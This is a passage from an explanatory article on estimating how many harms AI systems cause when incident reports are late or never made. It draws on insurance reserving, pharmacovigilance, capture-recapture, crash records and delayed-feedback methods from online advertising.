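Publicity can distort the estimate in the other direction. If a news story in month 3 prompts eight more people to report harms from month 1, the last growth factor rises from 1.25 to 1.75. The estimate for month 3 rises from 15.5 to 21.6, although the developer has learned nothing new about month 3.

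Mack warned insurers about changes of this kind, which affect every row of the triangle at once, and the companion paper includes a test for them. The test is little help with only a few months of data. Höhle and an der Heiden had more success by including in their model the date on which reporting changed. They also suggest estimating delays only from recent cases, so that the estimates adapt to a change automatically, though they are then based on fewer cases. An analyst can often find the date of a law or a news story, but may not know when a company decided to hold reports back.

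The average reporting delay can also change when the mix of harms changes. Suppose an update prevents crashes but introduces subtle errors that people take months to notice. The average delay will lengthen even if people report each kind of harm as quickly as before. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) lets both the frequency of events and their reporting delays vary with the features of each event. This method could model crashes and subtle errors separately, provided there are enough reports of both.

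A newly released system has no history of reports. After one month, the developer in the triangle has 10 reports and no growth factor to multiply them by. After three months, the factor of 1.25 is still based only on harms from month 1. The developer can borrow delays from an earlier model, but these may be out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that AI changes too fast for insurers' usual models of past losses to stay predictive. Delays may be more stable than harm rates, since they depend partly on how quickly people notice harms and complain, but the developer would still need to check borrowed delays.

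Counts of zero cause the most trouble, because multiplying them by a growth factor leaves them at zero. In the running example, about 1.8 reports are expected over 20 weeks, so nearly every weekly count is zero both before and after correction. Lawless's method also gives these zeros no margin of error, so it treats a week with no reports yet as certain never to have any.

Höhle and an der Heiden's Bayesian approach can give an estimate above zero for a period with no reports yet, because it starts with a prior for the number of cases in each period. The estimate then depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives the prior. Suppose month 3 has no reports yet and the prior has a mean of 20 eventual reports. If the prior has the weight of one month of data, the approach estimates that 6.4 reports are still to come. If it has a tenth of that weight, the estimate is 1.6.

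Recent work on insurance claims has the same difficulty with sparse data. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) uses a distribution that allows for scattered zeros and for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. But if a whole row or column is zero, the model has no finite estimate for it, and near-zero cells can make standard errors very large. The model also works poorly on small triangles, because it needs about two parameters for every period. The three-month triangle has six figures and would need six parameters, which leaves no data to check the fit.

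The paper's remedies all add structure that the data can't supply. For example, the analyst can assume that delays follow a smooth curve, or pull the estimates for individual periods towards a common average. For AI incidents, this usually means combining weeks into months, or similar systems into groups, even though doing so hides differences within each month or group.

Without such structure, the estimates can be implausibly large. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) tests methods on insurers' records, including triangles in which up to 53 of the 55 cells are zero. Ten of the refitted models produced reserves more than 50 times the total already paid, and the paper leaves them out of its scores.

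### Late, or never?

In step 3 of Lawless's method, the analyst assumed that every report arrives within two months. The analyst can't test this with the data, because no harm in the triangle is more than two months old. The method therefore estimates how many reports will arrive within the longest delay it covers and leaves out any that take longer.

The gap between a nowcast and the eventual number of reports can be large. At week 20 in the running example, a perfect nowcast covering delays of up to 20 weeks would raise the expected count from 1.8 reports to 3.2, but people will eventually send 5.

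Insurers multiply their estimates by a "tail factor" to cover claims that take longer to arrive than any in the triangle. *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1999) shows how to include this factor in the standard error. In the example, the correct tail factor is 5 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.6, but an analyst couldn't learn this from 20 weeks of reports. They would have to take it from older systems with a longer record, or assume a value.

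With only a short record, an analyst can't tell slow reporting from rare reporting. Suppose a second assistant also causes 50 harms in 20 weeks, but people eventually report every one, with exponential delays averaging 265 weeks, or about five years. By the end of week 20, it too would have 1.8 reports on average. The average delay of those reports would be about 6.6 weeks, compared with 5.6 for the original assistant, a difference too small to detect from two reports.

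The two records become distinguishable only with time. By week 100, people would have sent about 5 reports about the original assistant's first 20 weeks and about 14 about the second assistant's. Almost no reports would still be to come for the original, compared with 36 for the second. Many developers will have replaced the assistant by then.

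## How many harms are never reported, and can the share be measured?

By waiting long enough, a developer can learn whether reports are few only because they arrive slowly, but not whether harms are rare or just rarely reported. The assistant in the running example harms 1 case in 20,000, and people report 10% of those harms. Suppose a competitor's assistant harms only 1 case in 200,000 and its users report every harm. With the same usage and the same delays, both developers can expect 1.8 reports by the end of week 20 and 5 once all reports have arrived. But the first assistant has caused about 50 harms and the second about 5.

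An analyst can't distinguish the two assistants by collecting more data of the same kind. If usage doubles, both expected counts double. If harms occur independently, any given sequence of reports has the same probability for both assistants, because that probability depends on λ and π only through their product. This means λ and π are not separately identifiable from the reports. Separating them requires information from outside the reporting system, such as another record of the same harms or an investigation that looks for unreported harms.

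### News reports against crash records

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where a news-based incident record can be compared with one that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies testing these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

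According to the paper, the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months (54%) and never more than 4 in a month. The DMV received at least one collision report every month, and as many as 22, so an analyst who relied on the AIID would have missed collisions in the 46 months when it had no incidents. However, the paper also gives the monthly range of collisions as 0 to 22, which contradicts the claim that there was at least one every month.

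The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Each count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

The correlation is weak partly because the counts are small. Suppose collisions averaged 9 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 10% of them. The correlation between monthly collisions and monthly press reports would be only about 0.49, even with a constant reporting rate, because chance causes most of the variation in a count that averages less than one a month. The observed correlation is much lower, which suggests that press coverage depends on more than the number of collisions.

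Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort the months into their six phases of harm. The two labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This kappa compares labels for whole months, so it doesn't measure how many crashes appear in both records. It could not have exceeded about 0.40, because the months with no AIID incident got the label "No Evidenced Occurrence", which no DMV month got. But even among the 39 months with an AIID incident, the labels agreed in only 13.

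Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the AIID counts by up to six months in either direction, the correlation was highest, at 0.199, with a two-month shift. Two months is a plausible delay for the press, but the correlation was not statistically significant and, even if real, accounts for only 4% of the variation. Shifting every count by the same amount also can't add crashes that no journalist covered, or correct delays that range from days to more than a year. And if the monthly AIID counts were based on incident dates, as the paper describes them, most of the delay was already gone.

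Reported collisions and AIID counts can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, but the AIID count was higher over the next six months than over the previous six because the press was writing about Cruise. That rise was well within the range of chance, but an analyst using only the AIID would have seen no sign that Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

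Dividing the number of AIID incidents by the number of DMV collisions would not give π, because the two records have different criteria for inclusion. The DMV collects reports of collisions involving test vehicles in California, however minor, while the AIID accepts near misses and software faults from anywhere. The AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents even include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. To estimate π, somebody would have to check whether each DMV collision appears in the AIID. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals instead, so their result shows that the AIID is a poor guide to crashes, but not what share of crashes it misses.

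### Missing reports in medicine

Medical researchers have done this kind of case-by-case checking for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for harmful side effects, then checked how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system, which relies on people to send reports. In the median study, 94% had not. The figure was between 82% and 98% in the middle half of the studies, so π was between 2% and 18%.

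Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. In some general-practice studies, doctors failed to report 80% of serious reactions, compared with 95% of all reactions, but in hospital studies of serious reactions the median was still 95%. Intensive searches also miss some reactions, so the true unreported shares may be higher.

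In the running example, an empty log at week 20 limits the rate of reported harms, λ × π, to about 1 in 123,000. The harm rate λ could then be as high as 1 in 22,000 if 18% of harms are reported, or 1 in 2,500 if only 2% are.

Reporting rates vary even more among patients whom hospitals had already identified. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening drug reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and only 4% of them were reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions were reported, as were 47.5% of a group of 80 Australian patients with severe allergic reactions. All these patients were seriously ill and under medical care, yet π varied 18-fold. A developer borrowing a value of π from medicine could therefore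 justify almost any figure from 4% to about 72%.

AI medical devices are closer to the subject, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined all the AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 5.2% had any reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower shares than for other devices. AI devices may be safer, or harms may go unreported because doctors blame a missed tumour on the person who read the scan rather than the software.

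More devices had recalls than had adverse-event reports, and the difference means that at least one recalled device in ten had no reported adverse event. Some faults were therefore found without such reports. This doesn't prove under-reporting, because a company can recall a device for a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

Even when a report exists, it may not help much. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports about AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023, and found some columns entirely empty and others often vague, inaccurate or misleading. The reports also lacked information on whether the data used to train a device resembled the patients it was used on. MAUDE's problem codes don't isolate AI failures either, because the category for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and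 FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

Underreporting also makes it hard to compare manufacturers. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analysed 8,617 MAUDE reports about catheters that remove blood clots. MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures doctors performed, and manufacturers differ in how readily they report, so the paper estimates only relative rankings. A manufacturer could rank badly because its catheters are dangerous, because it sells a lot of them, or because its staff report every problem.

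### Registers, audits, surveys and planted events

The most direct way to estimate π is to take a complete register of harms and divide the number that people also reported by the total, as in the Canadian study. But registers exist mainly for harms that somebody already counts, such as crashes and deaths. No register lists everyone who received dangerous advice from a chatbot, and a π measured on fatal crashes is weak evidence of how often people report a misleading answer.

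Without a register, an auditor can take a random sample of cases and investigate each one, whether or not anyone complained. This works well for common harms, but rare ones require a very large sample. At 1 harm in 20,000 cases, the auditor would have to investigate 400,000 cases to find about 20 harms, of which people would have reported about 2. The estimate of π would be 10%, but with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Developers can reduce the work by using software to search their logs for likely harms.

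An auditor can compare rates without matching individual cases to reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. It compared the number of reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for reactions. An AI developer could do the same. If an audit finds harm in 1 case in 20,000 and the reporting system eventually receives 1 report for every 200,000 cases, the share of harms reported, π, is 10%. The comparison is fair only if the audited cases are as risky as the rest.

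Surveys are easier to run, because the analyst only has to ask people whether they have seen a harm and whether they reported it. But people can only answer for harms they noticed. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 82 of 132 health professionals (62%) said they had always reported suspected reactions, but 43 of those 82 had never suspected one and so had nothing to report. Of the 89 who had suspected at least one, 50 (56%) had failed to report at some point.

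That figure is a share of professionals, not of reactions, so it isn't an estimate of π. A survey that asked about each harm would be better, but it would still overestimate π because it would leave out harms that users didn't notice. If users notice half of all harms and report 20% of those, π is 10%, but the survey would give 20%.

An analyst can also plant test events and count how many are reported. For example, a hospital could add old scans with known tumours to a radiologist's queue, show the software's wrong answer next to them, and count how many of the errors the radiologist reports. If 10 of 100 planted errors were reported, the estimate of π would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 18%. The hospital would have to remove the scans before anyone acted on them. Many AI harms cannot be imitated safely. For instance, nobody can ethically plant a chatbot conversation that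 encourages a real user to self-harm. Sending a fake complaint through the report form is safe, but it only tests whether the company records the complaints it receives.

### Estimating missing harms from two lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists of harms to estimate how many harms are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark the ones they catch, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked.

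Suppose one database holds 40 incidents, another holds 30, and 12 incidents appear in both. The second database has found 12 of the first one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all harms, then its 30 incidents imply a total of 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. In general,

total harms ≈ (incidents in list A × incidents in list B) ÷ incidents in both

The two lists together hold 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 harms appear in neither.

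The estimate is imprecise because it divides by a small number, the 12 matches. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130 harms. The analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. Missing 3 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the lists are independent, so that a harm in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the other. News-based lists break this assumption because journalists and editors are drawn to the same famous cases. Suppose there are really 500 harms, of which 20 are famous:

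| | Harms | In list A | In list B | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Obscure | 480 | 24 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Total | 500 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100, although the true number is 500. List B holds 70% of the famous harms but only about 3% of the obscure ones. Nearly all the harms on both lists are famous, so the analyst thinks list B is far more complete than it is.

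Applying the formula to famous and obscure harms separately would recover the right total in this example, since 16 × 14 ÷ 11.2 = 20 and 24 × 16 ÷ 0.8 = 480. In practice the analyst would find zero, one or perhaps two obscure harms in both lists. The estimate for obscure harms would be 384 with one and 192 with two, and with none there would be no finite estimate. Dividing the harms into groups also can't account for those that could never have entered either list.

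Existing AI incident databases are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents as of May 2024 had come from AIAAIC. An analyst might otherwise have used AIAAIC, a separate database of AI incidents and controversies, as the second list.

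Copying between lists inflates the overlap, as an incident's fame does. If the editors of list B had copied 4 of the 12 shared incidents from list A, only 8 of list B's other 26 incidents would be independent matches, and the estimated total would rise from 100 to 130.

The formula can also give too high a total, for example if one list covered mostly American incidents and the other mostly European ones, and so shared few incidents. For news-based lists with the same sources, an underestimate seems much more likely, so the capture–recapture total is best treated as a rough minimum.

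Some harms have too few usable entries for the method to work. In the case study of chatbots and self-harm, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories. The AIID had six. Even if only one case appeared in both sources, the formula would give a total of 18, compared with an estimated 4 million failed conversations.

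### When the share stays unknown

If no method gives a credible value for π, the analyst can still report a range. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point to the economist Charles Manski's bounds as a tool for incident databases. The analyst starts with the range the data imply without any assumptions, then shows how much each assumption narrows it.

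Suppose the developer withdraws the assistant after 1,000,000 cases and eventually receives 5 genuine reports. Without an assumption about π, the share of harms that are reported, the developer can conclude only that the assistant caused between 5 and 1,000,000 harms. If π is at least 2%, there were at most about 250 harms. If π is also at most 18%, there were at least 28. Allowing for chance variation in the number of reports widens this range to about 9 to 580. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but readers can see which part of it comes from the reports and which from the assumed limits on π.

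Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates into four tiers by the evidence behind them:

1. The analyst reads the number directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
2. No complete source exists, so the analyst combines partial ones, as with the self-harm estimates.
3. No usable figures exist, and experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The experts can't agree, or the range exceeds the factor-of-100 limit, and the analyst gives no estimate.

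The analyst rates harm and exposure separately and gives the final result the lower of the two ratings, so that a precise count of users doesn't make a guess about harm look more reliable than it is.

But the top tier is too broad, because Mengesha and colleagues include registries of drug side effects in it. These registries often depend on spontaneous reports, and Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of such reports are never made. An official source can therefore be a poor measure of harm even if it is authoritative about what people reported.

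The paper also treats the number of harms in incident databases as a hard minimum for the true number, which holds only if the entries are real, separate harms. For 2025, a language model counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the AIID's 12 self-harm entries. Nearly all came from two general stories, one of them about OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Three other entries were safety tests, and only six described individual people, so six would be a much safer minimum.

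Mengesha and colleagues used the fourth tier, abstention, for the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare what they do and nobody reports the attacks that fail. The factor-of-100 limit is still fairly permissive. It allows a range of 9–580 harms, although a developer would probably respond very differently to 9 than to 580. An analyst who publishes such a range should say that its two ends could lead to different responses, and should avoid picking a number from the middle.

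### Do trends survive a steady bias?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute numbers, because stable biases cancel out if analysts measure both periods in the same way. The arithmetic is correct:

change in reports per case = change in λ × change in π

If π is 10% in both years and reports per case double, then λ has doubled, and the analyst doesn't need to know that π was 10%. This inference fails if π changes. Suppose an update to the assistant halves its harm rate to 1 in 40,000, while growing press attention raises π from 10% to 20%. The developer still eventually receives 5 reports per million cases, so the report rate doesn't show the improvement.

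Press attention to AI has grown quickly, and this may have affected reporting in the self-harm case study. Matching AIID incidents rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, while estimated failures rose only about 1.7-fold, so incidents per estimated failure rose 3.6-fold. Individual cases alone rose from 2 to 6, a 1.8-fold increase per estimated failure. Chance could explain this smaller increase, since at least 6 of the 8 cases would have fallen in 2025 about 37% of the time even if reporting had been stable. But an analyst who assumed a stable π and used only the AIID would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when the usage data suggest the opposite.

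In Ghana, reports of drug side effects rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 per million in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). It is much more likely that more people reported side effects than that medicines became almost ten times as harmful in six years.

π can also fall as a technology becomes routine. For example, journalists may stop covering robotaxi collisions in a city once there have been many. Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID's count of autonomous-vehicle incidents stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles driven in California declined. They suggest that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the decline was not statistically significant, and the same pattern would appear if journalists were losing interest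 in minor crashes. The DMV's collision reports, divided by the same miles, would be a better test because they don't depend on press coverage.

An analyst can try to measure public attention and correct for it. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured it by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Even a clear result would have been ambiguous, because harm itself can draw attention. The deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024 caused a surge of attention, so correcting for attention would remove some of the real harm along with the bias.

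A trend in reports is still informative if it is larger than any plausible change in π, the share of harms that are reported. If the analyst is confident that π has at most doubled or halved, then a threefold rise in reports per case means that the harm rate has risen by at least half. Under the same assumption, a 50% rise in reports per case could occur whether the assistant had become more or less harmful.

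## Do machine-learning methods for late labels work for harms?

Machine-learning methods for late labels work well when nearly every outcome is eventually recorded, as purchases are, but most AI harms never are. The statistical methods described so far estimate totals from counts of reports. A developer who logs every case can also ask how likely it is that a particular decision was wrong, given that the assistant made it 60 weeks ago and nobody has complained. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem delayed feedback, meaning that the true outcome of a case (its label) arrives long after the prediction. They have studied it mostly in online advertising.

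### Clicks that turn into purchases later

Some advertisers pay only when a user buys something, so the advertising platform needs to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase. It trains a predictor on past clicks, but some people buy weeks after they click. The simplest systems record every click that has not yet led to a purchase as a negative. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) call the ones that later do lead to a purchase "fake negatives" in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*. Fake negatives make purchases seem rarer than they are, especially among the newest clicks, just as late harm reports make the newest weeks look safest.

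The platform could wait a month for the labels to become final, but its predictor would then be trained without data from this month's ads. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe this as a dilemma between complete labels and fresh data.

Platforms have an advantage over the editors of an incident database because they have a list of every click, including those without a purchase. Their data are therefore right-censored rather than right-truncated. An AI developer with good logs is in the same position, but outsiders usually aren't.

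### Chapelle's model of whether and when

Olivier Chapelle proposed an influential solution in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). His delayed-feedback model has two parts, which the platform fits jointly. One part estimates p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other assumes that delays are exponentially distributed and estimates m, the mean delay when a purchase does happen. Both p and m can vary with what the platform knows about the click.

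If a purchase arrived after a delay d, the likelihood of that observation is

p × (1/m) × exp(−d/m)

where exp is the exponential function. The first factor is the probability that the user buys at all, and the rest is the probability density of that particular delay. If a click has been silent for a time e, the likelihood is

1 − p + p × exp(−e/m)

because there are two ways to be silent. Either the user will never buy, with probability 1 − p, or the user will buy but takes longer than e. The platform chooses the p and m that make the observed mixture of purchases and silences most likely.

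This lets the platform use recent clicks without treating them as failures. The second formula equals 1 − p × F(e), where F(e) is the share of purchases that arrive within e. When e is much shorter than m, the formula is close to 1 whatever the value of p, so the click provides almost no information about p. When e is much longer than m, the formula is close to 1 − p, the likelihood of a true negative. For rare events, a silent case therefore counts as roughly F(e) of a negative. Effective exposure applies the same discount for delay.

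The exponential curve is a strong assumption, and later researchers replaced it with more flexible ones. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) objects that models of this kind are hard to use when a platform updates its predictor continuously. Most later work addresses that problem.

### Waiting, weighting and correcting

One family of methods uses a waiting window. The platform waits for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and then labels each click by whether a purchase has arrived. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, write the result as

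short-window purchase rate = long-window purchase rate × F(window)

If 1% of clicks lead to a purchase within an hour, the eventual purchase rate could be 2%, if half of purchases happen that quickly, or 4%, if only a quarter do. The early labels fit both possibilities equally well. To tell them apart, the platform needs older clicks or late purchases that show how long people take to buy.

A second family, importance weighting, makes some training cases count more than others. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, proved that this gives consistent estimates, meaning that they approach the right answer as data accumulate. Each case gets the weight

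P(the eventual label is y) ÷ P(the label at training time is y)

where y is the label that the case has now, and both probabilities depend on the case's features. Suppose 2% of an assistant's decisions are wrong, people eventually report every error, and the mean delay is 20 weeks. Among decisions that are 20 weeks old, 63% of the errors have surfaced, so 1.26% of decisions carry an error label. Each of these gets a weight of 2 ÷ 1.26, or about 1.6, to stand in for the errors still to come. Each silent decision gets a weight just below 1.

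The weights are hard to calculate because the fraction's numerator is the quantity the predictor is supposed to learn. In practice, the platform estimates them with a separate model of delays trained on older data, and poor estimates lead to poor predictions.

The third family of methods corrects fake negatives when the true labels arrive. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena et al., 2019) tests ways of training on a stream in which every click is immediately entered as a negative. If a purchase follows, the platform adds a second copy of the click, labelled positive. With a 2% purchase rate, 100 clicks eventually produce 102 entries, of which 2 are positive, so the predictor learns a rate b of 1.96% instead of 2%. Calculating b ÷ (1 − b) recovers the 2%.

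Ding and colleagues avoid the duplicates by using influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how the predictor's parameters would have differed if a given click had carried the right label. The platform then adjusts the parameters without retraining the predictor. Their method assumes that every recorded purchase is genuine, so labels only change from negative to positive.

*Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that delayed-feedback methods often assume a stable pattern of delays. Nowcasts have the same weakness.

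### How well the methods work in advertising

By 2026 the best methods recovered most of what an advertising platform loses because of delay. Li and colleagues, who work for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared ten earlier methods with their own, TWICE. It learns the delay between click and purchase from purchases as they arrive, and accounts for the mix of click dates behind each day's purchases. If traffic doubled last week, for example, short delays will be too common among today's purchases, even though users buy no faster than before.

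The results come from two datasets, each covering 60 days of clicks and all purchases within 30 days of a click. The public one, from the advertising company Criteo, has 15.61 million clicks, 22.66% of which led to a purchase or other desired action. The other, an industrial advertising dataset, has 174.09 million clicks, 0.64% of which led to one. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random click that led to a purchase above a random click that didn't. The brackets show how much of the gap between ignoring the delay and having complete labels each method closed.

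| Method | Criteo | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | 0.8353 (0%) | 0.9076 (0%) |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8366 (18%) | 0.9090 (9%) |
| Yasui and Fujita's weighting | 0.8378 (34%) | 0.9114 (25%) |
| Ding and colleagues' influence functions | 0.8394 (56%) | 0.9152 (51%) |
| TWICE | 0.8413 (82%) | 0.9185 (73%) |
| Complete labels (impossible in practice) | 0.8426 (100%) | 0.9226 (100%) |

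In an eight-day live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, TWICE raised conversions by about 2% compared with the company's existing system. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. Kuaishou was testing its own method, although other researchers can repeat the Criteo comparison.

Even ignoring the delay completely lowers AUC by less than one percentage point on the Criteo data. AUC only measures whether the predictor puts clicks in the right order, and a delay that affects all ads equally doesn't change the order. The right order is enough for choosing which ad to show, but a safety monitor has to estimate the harm rate, and a method that ranks cases perfectly could still underestimate that rate tenfold.

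Another recent advance concerns labels that change twice. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, released a dataset called CASCADE from the shopping app Taobao, which records clicks, purchases and refunds. They predict the chance that a user buys and keeps an item as

P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund after purchase))

In their preliminary test, predicting the two stages separately overestimated the number of kept purchases by 4%, while predicting the final outcome directly overestimated it by 24%. Their full method, TESLA, also weights each stage to account for its own delay.

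Reports of harm can be reversed too. A hospital might record a missed tumour and later find that nobody could have seen it on the scan. The two-stage approach would suit such disputes if they ended on a schedule. When Luo and colleagues charted purchase and refund rates, they could finalise their labels within six days, but a lawsuit about a chatbot can take years and end in a settlement without establishing whether the claim was true.

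### When some errors are never reported

All these methods treat a case as negative if it goes unreported for long enough. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classes labels that never arrive as delayed labels with infinite latency, but Chapelle's model cannot represent a wrong decision that nobody will ever report. It counts such a decision as correct after a few multiples of the mean delay.

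Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied missing labels in protein databases, where every listed protein belongs but an unlisted one may belong too. One specialised database held 2,453 records. A manual search of a sample of 4,906 records outside it found that 348, or about 7%, should have been included. Incident reports have the same structure, because a genuine report shows that a case went wrong, but a case without one is unlabelled and may also have gone wrong.

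Suppose an ordinary predictor learns to separate reported cases from all others. Its output for a case with features x is the probability that somebody reports it. Elkan and Noto showed that

P(wrong | x) = P(reported | x) ÷ c

where c is the probability that a wrong case carries a report. This holds only if c is the same for every wrong case, whatever its features, an assumption they call "selected completely at random". The true probability is then the predictor's output multiplied by a constant, so the predictor ranks cases correctly even if nobody knows c.

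For decisions of the same age, c combines under-reporting with delay. It equals the reporting probability π multiplied by F(e). If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, the chance that a silent decision is wrong is

P(wrong | silent) = p × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p × c)

Take 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong, with exponential delays averaging 20 weeks. After 60 weeks, 95% of the eventual reports have arrived.

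| After 60 weeks | If people eventually report every error | If people report only 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 200 |
| Reported so far | 190 | 19 |
| Silent decisions | 9,810 | 9,981 |
| Wrong among the silent | 10 | 181 |
| Chance that a silent decision is wrong | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The first column shows Chapelle's model, in which 60 weeks without a report reduces the chance of error from 2% to 0.1%. If only 10% of errors are ever reported, the same wait reduces it to 1.8%, and waiting longer would barely reduce it further.

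Both columns assume that the developer knows that 2% of decisions are wrong. A developer who fitted Chapelle's model to the reports would do much worse. If 10% of errors are reported, an error rate of 0.2% fits the reports perfectly, because they depend only on p × π. The model's estimate of the chance of error after 60 silent weeks would then be 0.01%, when the true figure is about 180 times higher.

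Elkan and Noto estimate c from the data by averaging the predictor's output over the reported cases. In a synthetic test, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. But to derive the estimate, they assume that the features of a reported case make it certain to be positive. That may be nearly true of a protein with a detailed description, but it is rarely true of a harm, because the developer often can't tell from its logs whether advice was wrong for a particular user.

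Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, their features don't distinguish them from the rest, and people eventually report 10% of the wrong ones. The predictor then gives every decision the same 0.2% chance of a report, so the average over the reported cases is also 0.2%. Without an audit, the developer would conclude that c is 0.2% instead of 10%, and that every decision was wrong.

### Why harms are harder than purchases

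Criteo's purchase dataset has about 3.5 million positive cases, and the industrial one has about 1.1 million. The assistant in the running example eventually produces one report every four weeks, so it would take about 85,000 years to produce 1.1 million. Hundreds of reports could be enough to train a simple model with a few features, but only 1.8 are expected by week 20.

Any method is also hard to check with so few reports. If no harms have been confirmed, the share of harms a predictor catches is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that common software silently replaces this result with 0 or 1, and they recommend giving no score instead. In the running example, there would be a 16% chance that the developer had no confirmed harms at week 20.

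Purchases also enter the record without anyone having to complain, because the seller has to process the payment and the advertising platform has a financial reason to match it to a click. Some purchases still go unmatched, but far fewer than 90%. The platform decides what counts as an outcome. Li and colleagues count a purchase on day 31 as a negative, so every label is final after 30 days. A developer can't exclude late harms this way, because a scan that missed a tumour was still wrong if doctors find the tumour two years later.

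The most serious obstacle is that the chance of an error being reported does depend on the case. Suppose an assistant serves two equally large groups and makes errors in 2% of decisions for each. Fluent English speakers report 18% of the errors that affect them, and other users report 2%. The developer's audit correctly finds that 10% of all errors are reported. Dividing each group's reports per decision by 10% gives estimated error rates of 3.6% and 0.4%, a ninefold difference when the true rates are equal. A developer who used this ranking to decide what to fix would neglect the users who report the least.

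Some newer methods allow the reporting probability to vary. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* explains that existing approaches either need an estimate of this probability for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise, and it proposes a more general assumption. But a developer can't tell from reports alone whether that assumption holds for a particular AI system, so they would still have to look for unreported errors in both groups.

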